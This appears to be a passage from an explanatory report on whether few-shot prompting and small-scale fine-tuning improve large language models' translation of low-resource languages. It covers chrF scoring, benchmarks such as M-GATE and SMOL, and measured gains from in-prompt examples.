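# Can Few-Shot Prompting and Small-Scale Fine-Tuning Close the Gap for Languages with Very Little Training Data?

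## What is the gap, and what would closing it mean?

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of documents. This first, general round of training, called pretraining, is the source of almost everything the model can do in a language. Current models write fluent English, Spanish and Mandarin. They write most of the world's other languages badly or not at all, because the training collection contained little text in them. Researchers usually call languages with very little data "low-resource".

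For most of these languages, nobody can collect the billions of words of text that are missing, so researchers have tried methods that need less text. One is to include translated sentences, a dictionary or a grammar in the prompt when asking the model to translate. Another is to fine-tune the model on hundreds or thousands of sentences. How much these methods can achieve depends on what caused the gap, and whether they "close" it depends on what the results are compared with.

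### Where the gap comes from

Ethnologue's *How many languages are there in the world?* lists 7,164 languages, of which roughly 40% are endangered, often with fewer than 1,000 users left. Speakers are distributed very unevenly among them. *Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues, 2026), a Meta paper on translation for 1,600 languages, cites estimates that slightly less than half of humanity speaks one of the 20 most used languages natively, and that 88% of people speak one of the top 200 as a first or second language.

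Written text online is more lopsided still. English accounts for nearly half of all web addresses, according to the World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* (August 2026). OBDILCI, an observatory of languages on the internet, gives a much lower estimate of about 20% of web pages in *www state of multilingualism*. The disagreement matters little for the languages with the least text online.

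For *FineWeb2*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) built a pretraining collection for every language they could find in 96 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They set aside the English documents, which were about 40% of the total. The rest covered 1,868 language-script pairs, but only 203 of these had at least 10,000 documents. In 70% of the pairs, more than half the documents came from sites related to the Bible or Wikipedia.

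Some of the scarcity comes from errors in sorting text by language. Common Crawl labels its pages with a detector that recognises 160 languages, and a pipeline that relies on such a detector discards or mislabels text in any other language. Better detectors still mistake text in a large language for a small, closely related one. Penedo and colleagues found that text in the larger language sometimes made up more than 90% of what the detector had labelled as the smaller one.

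How does the amount of text turn into skill? Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, fitted a formula to 774 training runs, with models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers, or weights, inside a network). The formula predicts the loss, which is the model's average error on unseen text in a given language:

loss = E + A / Nᵅ + B / Dᵝ

N is the number of parameters, and D is the effective amount of text. E is the unpredictability in natural language that no model can remove, and the other letters are constants fitted to the runs. If D is small, the last term stays large no matter how much N increases.

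D includes text in the language itself and text in other languages, weighted by how much each one helps. Languages that share a script or a family help each other most, so a language with very little data can benefit from a related language with much more, if it has one. Accounting for this help made the formula more accurate. When Longpre and colleagues gave the most relevant languages their own weights, the share of variance that the formula explained on unseen mixtures of languages rose from 0.66 to 0.82.

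Repeating text helps a model less than adding new text. In the same formula, each further pass over a text counts for less, and the total approaches a ceiling of U(1 + 1/λ), where U is the amount of distinct text and λ is the rate at which repetition loses value. With an illustrative λ of 0.5, a million words could never be worth more than three million distinct words, however often they were repeated. Applying the formula to most of the languages considered here is an extrapolation, because the smallest language in the main fits was Swahili, which has far more text than they do. Other evidence also suggests that repetition has limits. *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) reports that training a model more often on its scarcest languages can lower performance, because text in those languages tends to be noisy.

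### Understanding a language and writing it

"Skill in a language" covers both understanding and generation, and a model may understand a language it cannot write. Translation *into English* tests understanding, while translation *into the language* tests generation, which is usually much harder. A model translating into English writes in the language it knows best, and it can work out the input partly from names, loanwords, related languages and guesses from context. To translate into the other language, it has to produce the right words with the right endings and spelling. Alastruey and colleagues found that many existing models could interpret languages in which they could not produce anything resembling the target text. Their own system performs non-trivially when translating from 1,600 languages but into only about 1,200.

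Fluent English can hide a model's partial understanding of the language it is translating. *Building Machine Translation Systems for the Next Thousand Languages* (2022) describes how Google trained a translator largely without translated text for the new languages. In one example, the model was given a sentence in Akan, a language of Ghana, meaning that a lion is stronger than a tiger. It produced "I think the hyena's hotter than the elephant." The model had learned from context that the nouns were animals, but not which animals.

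### What each method changes

In-context learning leaves the model's weights unchanged. The model instead draws on material that the user puts in the prompt, the text it reads before it answers. The user has to include this material again with every request. A zero-shot prompt contains only the request. A 10-shot prompt adds ten solved examples, typically parallel sentences (sentences paired with their translations). Many-shot prompts contain hundreds or thousands of examples.

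Fine-tuning changes a model's weights by training it further on a small, targeted set of examples, here usually a few hundred to several thousand sentences. LoRA, a variant that needs fewer computing resources, trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed.

The same translated sentences can serve as prompt examples or as fine-tuning data. For *SMOL*, Caswell, Nielsen and colleagues (2025) had professionals translate 863 English sentences into 81 languages and up to 584 short documents into 100 languages, then used the translations in both ways. The material averages about 52,000 words per language, roughly the length of a short novel. Pretraining, by contrast, typically uses trillions of tokens, which are words or word fragments.

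Continued pretraining also changes the weights, but on a scale closer to that of the original training. It aims to supply a large amount of text in the missing language, and much of that text can be untranslated. To continue pretraining Llama 3, an open model from Meta, Alastruey and colleagues assembled about 600 million sentences of Bible text in about 1,600 languages, 500 million sentences of mostly web-mined translations for about 200 languages, and up to 50,000 web documents for each of more than 2,000 languages.

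They also plotted translation quality on Bible passages against the amount of parallel text available for each language. Quality shifted clearly at about one million items, most of them single sentences, and changed again at about 40,000, which is roughly a Bible plus one more source. Prompting and small-scale fine-tuning work with far less, such as a few thousand sentences. If they succeed, it must be because the model already has something for the new sentences to activate, whether from stray pretraining text or from a related language. Consistent with this, some languages in the plot with fewer than 1,000 parallel items translate well, probably because they closely resemble a well-resourced language.

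### How chrF scores a translation

Most of the evidence on these methods comes as chrF scores, which run from 0 to 100. The metric compares a translation with a human reference by counting shared character n-grams, that is, runs of n consecutive characters, for every n from 1 to 6. Precision (P) is the share of the translation's n-grams that also occur in the reference, and recall (R) is the share of the reference's n-grams that occur in the translation. Both are averages over the six lengths. As Popović (2017), in *CHRF++*, defines it, the score is

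chrF = 100 × (1 + β²) × P × R / (β² × P + R)

with β = 2, which gives recall twice the weight of precision.

Suppose the reference is the Swahili word *ninasoma*, "I am reading", and the model writes *anasoma*, "she is reading".

| N-gram length | In the translation | In the reference | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 8 | 6 |
| 2 | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| 3 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
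| 6 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

Averaging 6/7, 5/6, 4/5 and so on gives a precision of 0.735. Averaging 6/8, 5/7, 4/6 and so on gives a recall of 0.594. The score is 100 × 5 × 0.735 × 0.594 / (4 × 0.735 + 0.594), or about 61.8. If the model had written the longer word and the reference were the shorter one, the score would be 70.1, because leaving characters out lowers the score more than adding them.

A metric that compares whole words would give this translation zero, which is too harsh for languages that build long words out of many parts. But chrF gives it 62, even though it is about the wrong person. The variant chrF++ adds single words and word pairs to the average, which Popović found brought scores somewhat closer to human judgements. It lowers this translation's score to 52.9 because its only word does not match.

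### What a score can and cannot show

A chrF of 40 can reflect different translation quality in different languages. Scripts that write few or no separate vowels give the metric fewer characters to match, and spelling with many doubled letters, as in Oromo, may inflate the score. Google's researchers also asked people to rate their translations, and some languages with lower scores received better ratings. Raters judged the Tigrinya output very good, though it scored only 22.1. Nigerian Pidgin output scored around 60, but trusted native speakers called it unusable. The model was writing something close to English, which shares many character sequences with Pidgin.

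*On the Evaluation Practices in Multilingual NLP* (2024) reports chrF++ scores of 67.2 for French, 30.2 for Amharic and 20.6 for Fon, a language of Benin. Acehnese, spoken in Indonesia, scores 42.4 in Latin script and 18.4 in Arabic script. Part of that difference may well come from worse translation and part from how the metric is calculated, but the scores alone are not enough to determine how much each contributes.

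Within one language, it is hard to know how large a gain has to be before it matters. *Navigating the Metrics Maze* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) compared metric differences with human judgements for 6,530 pairs of translation systems. When two systems differed by 1.00 point of chrF, humans agreed with the metric's ranking about 70% of the time. Agreement rose to 85% at 2.12 points and 90% at 3.05.

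Other studies put the threshold in different places. *No Language Left Behind* (2022), the paper on Meta's 200-language translation system, states that evaluators could often detect a gain of 0.5 chrF++ and almost always a gain of 1. Yet in its own comparisons, the languages where evaluators found a significant improvement had gained 2.5 to 3 points on average. *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT* (2026) had annotators compare outputs before and after tuning on about 50 sentences per language. They clearly preferred the tuned output in Traditional Chinese, which had gained 3.94 chrF++, but slightly preferred the original in Bengali, which had gained 1.98. Fifty sentences is a small sample, but it fairly represents what a reader would see. A two-point average gain can come from many small wording changes that no reader would care about, or from a few repaired sentences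 that everyone would notice.

### The test sets

Four test sets recur in this research. FLORES+ consists of sentences from English Wikimedia sites, professionally translated into more than 200 languages, so every language has the same content. SIB-200 reuses FLORES sentences to test whether a model can classify them by topic, such as politics or travel, in about 200 languages. Belebele tests reading comprehension in 122 language variants with four-option questions about short passages, so blind guessing scores 25%. Alastruey and colleagues introduced BOUQuET, a translation set written from scratch in several languages rather than in English alone, then extended by hand to 275. For most of the remaining thousands of languages, the only available test, if any, is a held-out part of the Bible.

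### Three yardsticks

The easiest comparison is with the same model before adaptation. It shows whether the examples or the fine-tuning had any effect. chrF is also most trustworthy here, because the language, test and underlying model all stay the same.

A harder baseline is a system trained on the language, such as a dedicated translator, which shows whether few-shot prompting or small-scale fine-tuning can replace that training. The result depends heavily on which system is chosen. Across 38 language pairs, Caswell and colleagues measured 40.0 chrF for the largest No Language Left Behind model and 43.2 for Google Translate, while Gemini 2.0 Flash, a general-purpose Google model, scored 40.2 without adaptation. Differences this small deserve little weight. Kocmi and colleagues found that a two-point gain on BLEU, an older word-overlap metric, matched human rankings about 90% of the time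 between versions of one system but only about 55% of the time between unrelated systems. They also advise against using chrF to compare unrelated systems.

The most demanding standard is the same model's performance in a well-resourced language. A speaker of a small language would probably consider the gap closed when the model serves them as well as it serves a speaker of Spanish. Because chrF scores can't be compared across target languages, testing this requires human ratings, accuracy on a test such as Belebele, or scores for translating the same set of sentences into English, where the reference text is the same for every source language.

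An invented example shows how much these standards can differ. A model translates FLORES+ sentences into English from a language with very little training data and scores 28. With ten examples in the prompt, it scores 34. A system trained on the language scores 46, and the original model scores 61 when it translates the same sentences from Spanish. Readers of the translations would very likely notice the six-point gain from the prompt, so the method succeeds when compared with the unadapted model. But it closes only a third of the 18-point gap to the trained system and less than a fifth of the 33-point gap to Spanish. A paper that reported only the rise from 28 to 34 would be accurate, but its readers could not tell whether the trained system scored 46 or 35.

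## How far behind are these languages in current models?

*M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), a benchmark from the translation company RWS, tested 53 models in 30 languages with zero-shot prompts, which show the gap before any adaptation. The models date from May 2024 to June 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5 series and Anthropic's Claude are the two strongest families on translation. According to tcworld's *How well do AI models really master different languages?*, the public leaderboard has since grown to 70 models, and GPT-5.5 is still the best translator. A search found no results for the newer Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6 or Gemini 4, which may do better.

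### Scoring a translation without a reference

In M-GATE's translation test, a model translates an English sentence into the other language. In a separate request, the same model translates its own output back into English. Three small models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google then compare the two English sentences and rate how much meaning survived, from 1 to 5. A 5 means that the key meaning is intact, even if the wording has changed. A 3 means that the core is there but something substantive is missing, such as a quantity or an implied accusation. The average rating is converted to a scale from 0 to 1:

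score = (rating − 1) / 4

A score of 0.75 corresponds to a rating of 4, which means minor loss of detail. Unlike chrF scores, these scores can be compared across languages, because the English sentences are the same for every language and the judges read only English.

The main results use the 50 hardest of 100 sentences. Many of these sentences depend on irony, allusions or idioms, or on keeping track of which of two people did what. Models would probably score higher on everyday text.

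Three professional linguists rated 300 of the same sentence pairs to check the machine judges. The average human and machine ratings correlated at 0.78, and agreement was just as good for the least-resourced languages. The judges were 0.29 points stricter than the linguists on the best-resourced languages but no stricter on the least-resourced ones, so the judges' ratings may slightly understate the gap.

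### The gap in ten languages

Burkert and colleagues sorted the languages into three groups of ten, mainly by their presence on the web and their support from institutions and AI companies. Each language in the bottom group accounts for at most 0.013% of Common Crawl pages. The table gives the hard-sentence scores for this group. In the "Reasoning" setting, the model works through a problem in text before it answers. GPT-4o dates from May 2024, and the other two models date from the first half of 2026.

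| Language | Share of Common Crawl | GPT-4o | GPT-5.5, no reasoning | GPT-5.5, high reasoning | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maltese | 0.003% | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Assamese | 0.004% | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Dzongkha | 0.0001% | 0.09 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Tigrinya | 0.001% | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Guarani | 0.001% | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Tagalog | 0.010% | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
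| Kyrgyz | 0.013% | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Kinyarwanda | 0.003% | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Fijian | 0.0001% | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Quechua | 0.001% | 0.07 | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| *Average of these ten* | | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| *Average of the nine best-resourced* | | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.90 |

GPT-5.5 with high reasoning and Claude Fable 5 average 0.82 and 0.81 across all 29 target languages, but 0.74 and 0.73 on these ten. The gap to the best-resourced languages is about 0.16, down from 0.45 for GPT-4o. Roughly two thirds of the gap on this test therefore closed in two years, without anyone adding examples to the prompt or fine-tuning on the test languages. With only 50 sentences per language, differences of a few hundredths between individual scores mean little.

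Many other models remain far behind. Mistral Medium 3.5 scores 0.84 on German but no more than 0.06 on six of the ten languages, which means that almost nothing is preserved in translation. The choice of model matters far more for Fijian than for German, where nearly every model does well.

A tokenizer cuts text into the tokens that a model reads, and it usually needs more of them for scripts that were rare in its training data. Google's tokenizer uses 3.4 times as many tokens per character for Tigrinya as for English, and Mistral's and NVIDIA's use 10 to 13 times as many. Companies charge by the token and limit the number of tokens in a prompt, so the same translated examples or dictionary entries cost more and take up more room in these languages.

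### Why equally scarce languages score differently

Across the 29 languages, the models' average score correlates at 0.86 with the logarithm of a language's share of Common Crawl, which would account for about three quarters of the variation in scores. Maltese is the clearest exception. It has the same share as Kinyarwanda and far fewer speakers (about half a million against 13 million), yet GPT-5.5 scores 0.88 on Maltese and 0.67 on Kinyarwanda. Burkert and colleagues suggest that Maltese benefits from being an official language of the European Union, which brings carefully translated text and steady institutional investment. A web crawl is a poor measure of that kind of material.

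Some of the score differences between languages probably have nothing to do with the model's knowledge. GPT-5.5 with high reasoning scores 0.78 on Dzongkha and does no better on Finnish (0.78) or Indonesian (0.77), which have thousands of times more web text. A likely reason is that Finnish and Indonesian use one pronoun for both "he" and "she". A good Finnish translation of "she dismissed his concerns" may not show who is who, so the model has to guess when translating back into English. Many of the hard sentences depend on this kind of attribution.

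Fijian, Quechua, Guarani, Kyrgyz, Tagalog and Kinyarwanda also lack separate words for "he" and "she". They average 0.69 with GPT-5.5, about 0.20 behind the best-resourced group but only about 0.08 behind Finnish and Indonesian. Burkert and colleagues did not test whether the missing distinction explains the lower scores, but they warn that a score reflects both the model's ability and how hard it is to carry a meaning between English and the other language.

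The choice of test sentences may also have lowered the scores for Fijian and Kinyarwanda. To find harder sentences, the researchers tested candidates in seven languages, including these two, and kept some because models did badly on them in those languages. Quechua and Guarani were not among the seven, so their low scores are harder to attribute to this selection.

### Fijian across successive models

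OpenAI's models show what has changed between generations. These are their scores on Fijian, in order of release:

| Model | No reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.36 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.35 | – |
| GPT-5 | – | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.28 | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.39 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.42 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.50 | 0.65 |

Without reasoning, GPT-5.2 was barely better than GPT-4o, and only GPT-5.5 was clearly better. Reasoning added between 0.15 and 0.26 to the score of each model tested with and without it. It helped even more in Quechua, where GPT-5.5 went from 0.38 to 0.64.

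Since reasoning does not teach a model any Fijian, the words and grammar must already have been in the weights but not used when the model translated in one pass. This is encouraging for prompting methods, which also depend on knowledge that the model has but does not use by default. Reasoning does little, though, for a model that has hardly any knowledge of the language. Claude Haiku 4.5 scores 0.04 on Fijian with or without reasoning, and Mistral Small 4 scores 0.01 in both cases.

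The jump in Anthropic's models is harder to interpret. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 0.42 on Fijian with reasoning, and Claude Fable 5 reached 0.62. The gain could have come from a larger model, more Fijian text or better use of related languages, and the benchmark can't distinguish between these causes. Burkert and colleagues note that some AI companies exclude certain languages from their training data while others deliberately invest in them. A sudden improvement may therefore reflect a company's decision about one language, and other languages may not benefit.

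These jumps also make older results on adaptation harder to interpret. Suppose a researcher in 2024 had used a carefully built prompt to raise GPT-4o's Fijian score from 0.36 to 0.50. GPT-5.5 now reaches that score without any adaptation. The experiment would still show that the prompt worked on GPT-4o, but it would provide little evidence about whether the same prompt improves a newer model.

### What happens over a longer chain

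In *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026) used a much longer round trip. Each model translated 200 English texts, including research abstracts and informal writing, through four languages in turn and then back into English. Their African chain runs through Swahili, Arabic, Hausa and Amharic, and their South American chain through Portuguese, Quechua, Spanish and Guarani.

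A judge model then deducted 1 point for each minor error, 5 for each major one and 25 for each critical one, such as an invented passage or a complete loss of meaning. A text needed at least 80 points to pass, so a single critical error was enough to fail it.

| Chain | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Well-resourced languages (average of three chains) | 97% passed | 89% passed |
| African | 78.5% | 60% |
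| South American | 40% | 4% |

Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, had the second-best average over the African and South American chains. Of the 22 model versions in the study, 16 passed fewer than one text in ten on those two chains.

The size of the drop depends on how the judge scores the texts. On the average error score, Gemini 3 Flash got 75.4 on the two chains and the next model got 43.7. When the judge gave each text an overall mark from 0 to 100, they got 79.4 and 64.4. The heavy penalty for critical errors therefore accounts for much of the gap between the two models, although Gemini 3 Flash is far ahead under both methods.

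Long chains also make individual translations look worse than they are. The South American chain has five steps, four of which go into or out of Quechua or Guarani. If the Portuguese step were free of errors and each of the other four succeeded 80% of the time, about 41% of texts would get through the whole chain correctly (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Gemini 3 Flash's 40% is therefore consistent with a success rate of about 80% on each of those four steps. On the same assumptions, Gemma's 4% would imply about 45% per step.

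The two benchmarks broadly agree where they overlap. In M-GATE, Gemma 4 31B scores 0.23 on Quechua and 0.22 on Guarani, and Qwen3 235B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, scores 0.00 and 0.06. But Skorobogat and colleagues tested no Claude model and none of OpenAI's commercial models, so a collapse among the models in their longer test doesn't show that every current model would collapse. In M-GATE, GPT-5.5 with high reasoning outscores Gemini 3 Flash by 0.64 to 0.52 on Quechua and 0.74 to 0.50 on Guarani.

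### What a round trip can miss

Neither study had Fijian or Quechua speakers read the translations. This is a serious limitation, because the same model translates the text into the language and back into English. If a model can't produce the Fijian word for "settlement", it might invent one that resembles the English. A Fijian reader wouldn't understand it, but the model may well translate it back to "settlement" and receive a perfect score. A model can also produce a good translation and then translate it back incorrectly. Round-trip scores don't show which direction failed, which matters because translating into these languages is usually harder than translating out of them.

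The human checks leave the question open. The linguists who validated M-GATE saw only the English sentences. Skorobogat and colleagues found a correlation of 0.94 between their method's results and user ratings on LMArena, a site where people compare models' answers. But that comparison covered six model versions and seven large languages: Chinese, French, German, Japanese, Korean, Russian and Spanish.

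M-GATE's other main test raises some concern about the quality of the models' writing. Linguists wrote sentences in each language, and models had to decide whether each one contained an error. In one Fijian example, the writer used *kana*, "to eat", where the sentence needs *kania*, "to eat something". Three of the five models used to select sentences missed the error. Round-trip translation probably wouldn't reveal an error like this, because the English comes out the same.

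The test has 50 correct and 50 incorrect sentences per language. Its score is the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which compares right and wrong answers in both groups:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP counts the incorrect sentences the model caught, FN the incorrect ones it missed, TN the correct ones it accepted, and FP the correct ones it wrongly flagged. A perfect model scores 1, and random guessing scores about 0. On Fijian, GPT-5.5 with high reasoning scores −0.46, which corresponds to roughly 27% accuracy. According to tcworld, Meta's Muse Spark gets just 23% right. xAI's Grok 4.20 scores highest, although it is a much weaker translator.

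A model that knew no Fijian could get half right by guessing, so ignorance alone can't explain scores this far below chance. They come largely from how the researchers chose the sentences. They kept a sentence only if at least two of five models got it wrong, so other models with the same weaknesses fail on it too. GPT-5.5 scored 0.18 across all languages on these sentences, but 0.90 on a sample of ordinary errors not selected for difficulty. The Fijian result shows that the best translator has gaps in its knowledge of Fijian grammar, but doesn't measure how often the sentences it writes are wrong.

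### The languages outside the benchmarks

Fijian and Quechua are near the bottom of M-GATE, but they are far from the least-resourced of the world's languages. M-GATE includes only languages with a widely accepted standard form, settled spelling and an institution that sets the rules. All ten languages in its least-resourced group have official or similar standing in a country or province. Kurdish has millions of speakers but is excluded because it has two competing standards and two writing systems. A language with 800 elderly speakers and no agreed spelling would fall far short of these requirements.

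Bible translations make it possible to test many more languages. Alastruey and colleagues evaluated their own translation system and several existing models on Bible passages in about 1,560 languages. When the existing models translated into these languages, quality was near random for all but the best 300 to 400, leaving roughly three quarters or more without usable output. In the other direction, the researchers estimated that the best systems could produce passable English from somewhat more than 400 languages, compared with 221 for Meta's older No Language Left Behind model.

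Even these estimates may overstate the models' ability. Bible text makes up much of what the web contains in the smallest languages, so a model's pretraining data may include the test passages. Scores for translation into English are especially likely to be inflated, because a model that recognises a few names can reproduce the verse from one of the many English Bibles without understanding the rest of the sentence. The same model could fail on a clinic's instructions for taking a medicine, because it has no memorised English version to reproduce.

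## How much do ten examples in the prompt help?

Ten translated sentences in the prompt typically raise a general-purpose model's translation score by about two to four points. The gain can be far larger when the model fails without examples for a simple reason, such as writing in the wrong alphabet.

### Inside a 10-shot prompt

Lu, Jhajj and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Machine Translation*, used a plain template that shows how such a prompt works. For translation from English into Efik, a Nigerian language, the model reads the following, in this order:

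1. An instruction says that the model is an expert translator and that it will see pairs of text snippets.
2. Ten pairs follow. In each one, an English sentence comes after the label "English" and its translation after the label "Efik".
3. Another instruction announces one more English sentence and asks for the translation only, with no commentary.
4. The new sentence comes after the label "English". The prompt then ends with the label "Efik" and nothing after it.

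The model continues the text from there. Every earlier "Efik" label preceded an Efik translation of the English sentence above it, so the most likely continuation is a translation of the last English sentence.

The pairs can supply four kinds of information: the format of the answer, the spelling system, particular words and sentence patterns. Suppose a model knew no Swahili and its prompt paired "I am reading a book" with *ninasoma kitabu* and "She is cooking food" with *anapika chakula*. It could then translate "I am cooking food" as *ninapika chakula*. It would take the words for "cook" and "food" from the second pair and the sentence pattern from comparing both pairs, which suggests that *ni-* marks "I" and *a-* marks "she".

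This works only because the new sentence recombines parts of the old ones. Translating "I will cook fish" as *nitapika samaki* requires the future marker *-ta-* and the word for fish, and neither appears in the prompt. Ten sentences of 20 words contain about 200 words, many of them repeats. That can be enough to fully establish the format and the alphabet, but it covers only a small part of the vocabulary and grammar.

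### Fixing the alphabet and learning the words

For Tamazight, a Berber language of Morocco, most of the gain from ten examples came from the first. The test set uses the Tifinagh script, which is rare in pretraining text. Without examples, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 2.6 chrF++ when translating from English. Lu and colleagues found in the outputs that the model was writing valid Tamazight in Latin letters. One randomly chosen example switched it to Tifinagh and raised the score to 27.2, and nine more added only 1.8 points.

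Examples can also correct the format of a model's output. In a test of translation into Russian, described below, xAI's Grok 4.20 gave usable answers for only about three quarters of the sentences without examples. The rest failed checks for problems such as copied source text, added commentary or output in the wrong language. With four examples, nearly every answer passed.

Oro, another Nigerian language, is a harder case. It uses an extended Latin alphabet, so the model's main problem is probably that it knows very little Oro. Ten random examples raised Gemini 2.5 Flash from 13.6 to 24.8 chrF++, which would normally mean the translations had clearly improved. But Lu and colleagues also asked a native speaker to rate translations of one sentence about an oil leak from 0 to 100. The translation made with ten examples looked like Oro but scored 0. The one made with a single example also scored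 0, and it appears to be in Igbo, a Nigerian language with many more speakers. Only prompts with at least 100 examples produced anything the speaker found useful.

One sentence and one rater can't show how often this happens, although the researchers saw a similar pattern in Ibibio. The case does show how chrF++ can rise without any gain in meaning. A model that learns a language's typical letter sequences and short function words will match more of the reference, even if a reader learns nothing from the output.

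### Google's SMOL experiment

Caswell and colleagues at Google built SMOL ("Set of Maximal Overall Leverage") to get as much as possible out of a small translation budget. Ordinary sentences mostly repeat the same common words, so the researchers chose the 863 English sentences of SMOLSENT, the sentence part of the collection, to cover a broad range of words. The document part, SMOLDOC, is meant to cover a broad range of topics instead, and its longer texts show how sentences connect. Together with GATITOS, an earlier Google word list, SMOL offers translations of words, sentences and whole passages. The February 2025 version covers 115 languages, many of which had no public translation data before.

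The researchers then tested four general-purpose models with and without ten examples. These are the average chrF scores over 80 SMOLSENT language pairs, with no fine-tuning:

| Model | Zero-shot | 10-shot | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 29.9 | 34.1 | +4.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 35.6 | 37.7 | +2.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 37.5 | 39.7 | +2.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 38.9 | 38.9 | 0 |

A gain of 2.1 or 2.2 points is probably a real improvement, judging by Kocmi and colleagues' comparison with human ratings. But choosing a better model mattered more than adding examples. Even with ten examples, GPT-4o scored lower than the other three models did with none.

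On the 38 pairs that the dedicated translators also cover, Gemini 2.0 Flash without examples matched No Language Left Behind and scored three points below Google Translate. If ten examples added 2.1 points on these pairs too, they would close about 70% of that gap. The true figure could well be lower, because languages with a dedicated translator tend to have more text, so the model may have less to learn from the examples.

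OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since replaced all four models. The table shows how examples affected the best models of early 2025, and its zero-shot scores are a poor guide to how current models perform.

### Choosing examples that cover the sentence

Caswell and colleagues chose a different set of examples for each sentence to be translated. They report that random examples did much worse, but give no figures. Lu and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about three points higher on average with ten examples chosen for word overlap with the input than with ten random ones.

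SMOL's selector relies on chrF, used here to compare the input with candidate sentences. The stated aim is coverage, meaning that the examples should contain as much of the input as possible. Yet the paper describes picking the example with the *minimum* chrF to the input, and its appendices don't correct this. A short invented case shows why that is almost certainly a slip for "maximum". Let the input be "the dog ran":

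| Candidate example | chrF with the input |
|---|---|
| the dog sat | 52.1 |
| the dog lay | 52.1 |
| one cat ran | 17.7 |
| buy us milk | 0 |

Picking the maximum selects one of the sentences about the dog, whose translation probably contains the words the model needs for "the dog". The minimum would be "buy us milk", which shares no letters with the input.

Selecting by similarity and selecting by coverage lead to different choices when there is room for a second example. Ranking candidates by similarity alone would select both dog sentences, and the model would never see a translation of "ran". A selector that aims for coverage would ignore the parts of the input it has already matched and add "one cat ran". SMOLSENT suits this approach because its 863 sentences contain so many different words. But that variety also means a given word may appear in only one or two sentences, perhaps with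 an ending or a meaning that doesn't fit.

### Results with newer models

Lu and colleagues tested ten languages that had recently been added to FLORES+ or had improved test data there. The table shows chrF++ scores for translation from English into these languages with randomly chosen examples. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1, released in 2025, are newer than the models in SMOL but have also been superseded.

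| Language | Gemini 2.5 Flash, zero-shot | Gemini 2.5 Flash, 10-shot | GPT-4.1, zero-shot | GPT-4.1, 10-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mauritian Creole | 55.4 | 58.7 | 54.6 | 56.9 |
| Sudanese Arabic | 43.9 | 45.5 | 44.2 | 45.5 |
| Ladin | 38.9 | 45.5 | 31.9 | 33.5 |
| Quechua | 33.4 | 35.2 | 29.9 | 31.7 |
| Efik | 31.3 | 32.2 | 23.6 | 25.1 |
| Emakhuwa | 26.8 | 28.9 | 21.2 | 23.6 |
| Ibibio | 25.0 | 27.3 | 22.7 | 23.9 |
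| Anaang | 15.9 | 24.3 | 21.3 | 22.9 |
| Oro | 13.6 | 24.8 | 14.5 | 22.6 |
| Tamazight | 2.6 | 29.0 | 2.1 | 18.5 |

Ten random examples make a small difference for most of these languages. The median gain is 2.8 points for Gemini and 1.7 for GPT-4.1, close to what Caswell and colleagues found. The average gains are higher, at 6.5 and 3.8, but Tamazight alone accounts for about 40% of each.

Parshakov (2026), in *A Komi-Yazva-Russian Parallel Corpus and Evaluation Protocol*, found much larger gains with ten models, four of them from 2026 and the rest older. Komi-Yazva is an endangered language of the Perm region in Russia, related to Finnish. The data are 457 sentences from 74 stories in a linguist's 1961 book, each with a Russian translation. Stories repeat names and phrases, so Parshakov never gave a model examples from the story it was translating. For each sentence, the prompt included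 the four or eight most similar sentences from other stories, judged by shared sequences of three to five characters. All models ran with reasoning switched off. The scores are chrF:

| Model | No examples | 4 examples | 8 examples | Gain from 0 to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.0 | 50.3 | 52.1 | +7.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29.2 | 44.1 | 46.4 | +17.3 |
| Grok 4.20 | 21.4 | 39.2 | 42.5 | +21.2 |
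| GPT-5.4 | 16.4 | 32.5 | 33.2 | +16.8 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.3 | 27.3 | 28.1 | +12.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 14.6 | 26.8 | 25.9 | +11.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 14.3 | 24.7 | 26.7 | +12.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 13.8 | 27.3 | 29.2 | +15.4 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 13.2 | 23.3 | 24.2 | +11.0 |
| Qwen3 30B | 13.1 | 21.2 | 21.9 | +8.9 |

On average, 90% of the gain came from the first four examples. Adding four more sometimes made the results worse. DeepSeek's translations needed about 137 edits per 100 reference words with four examples and 221 with eight, which suggests that it was adding a lot of text that didn't belong.

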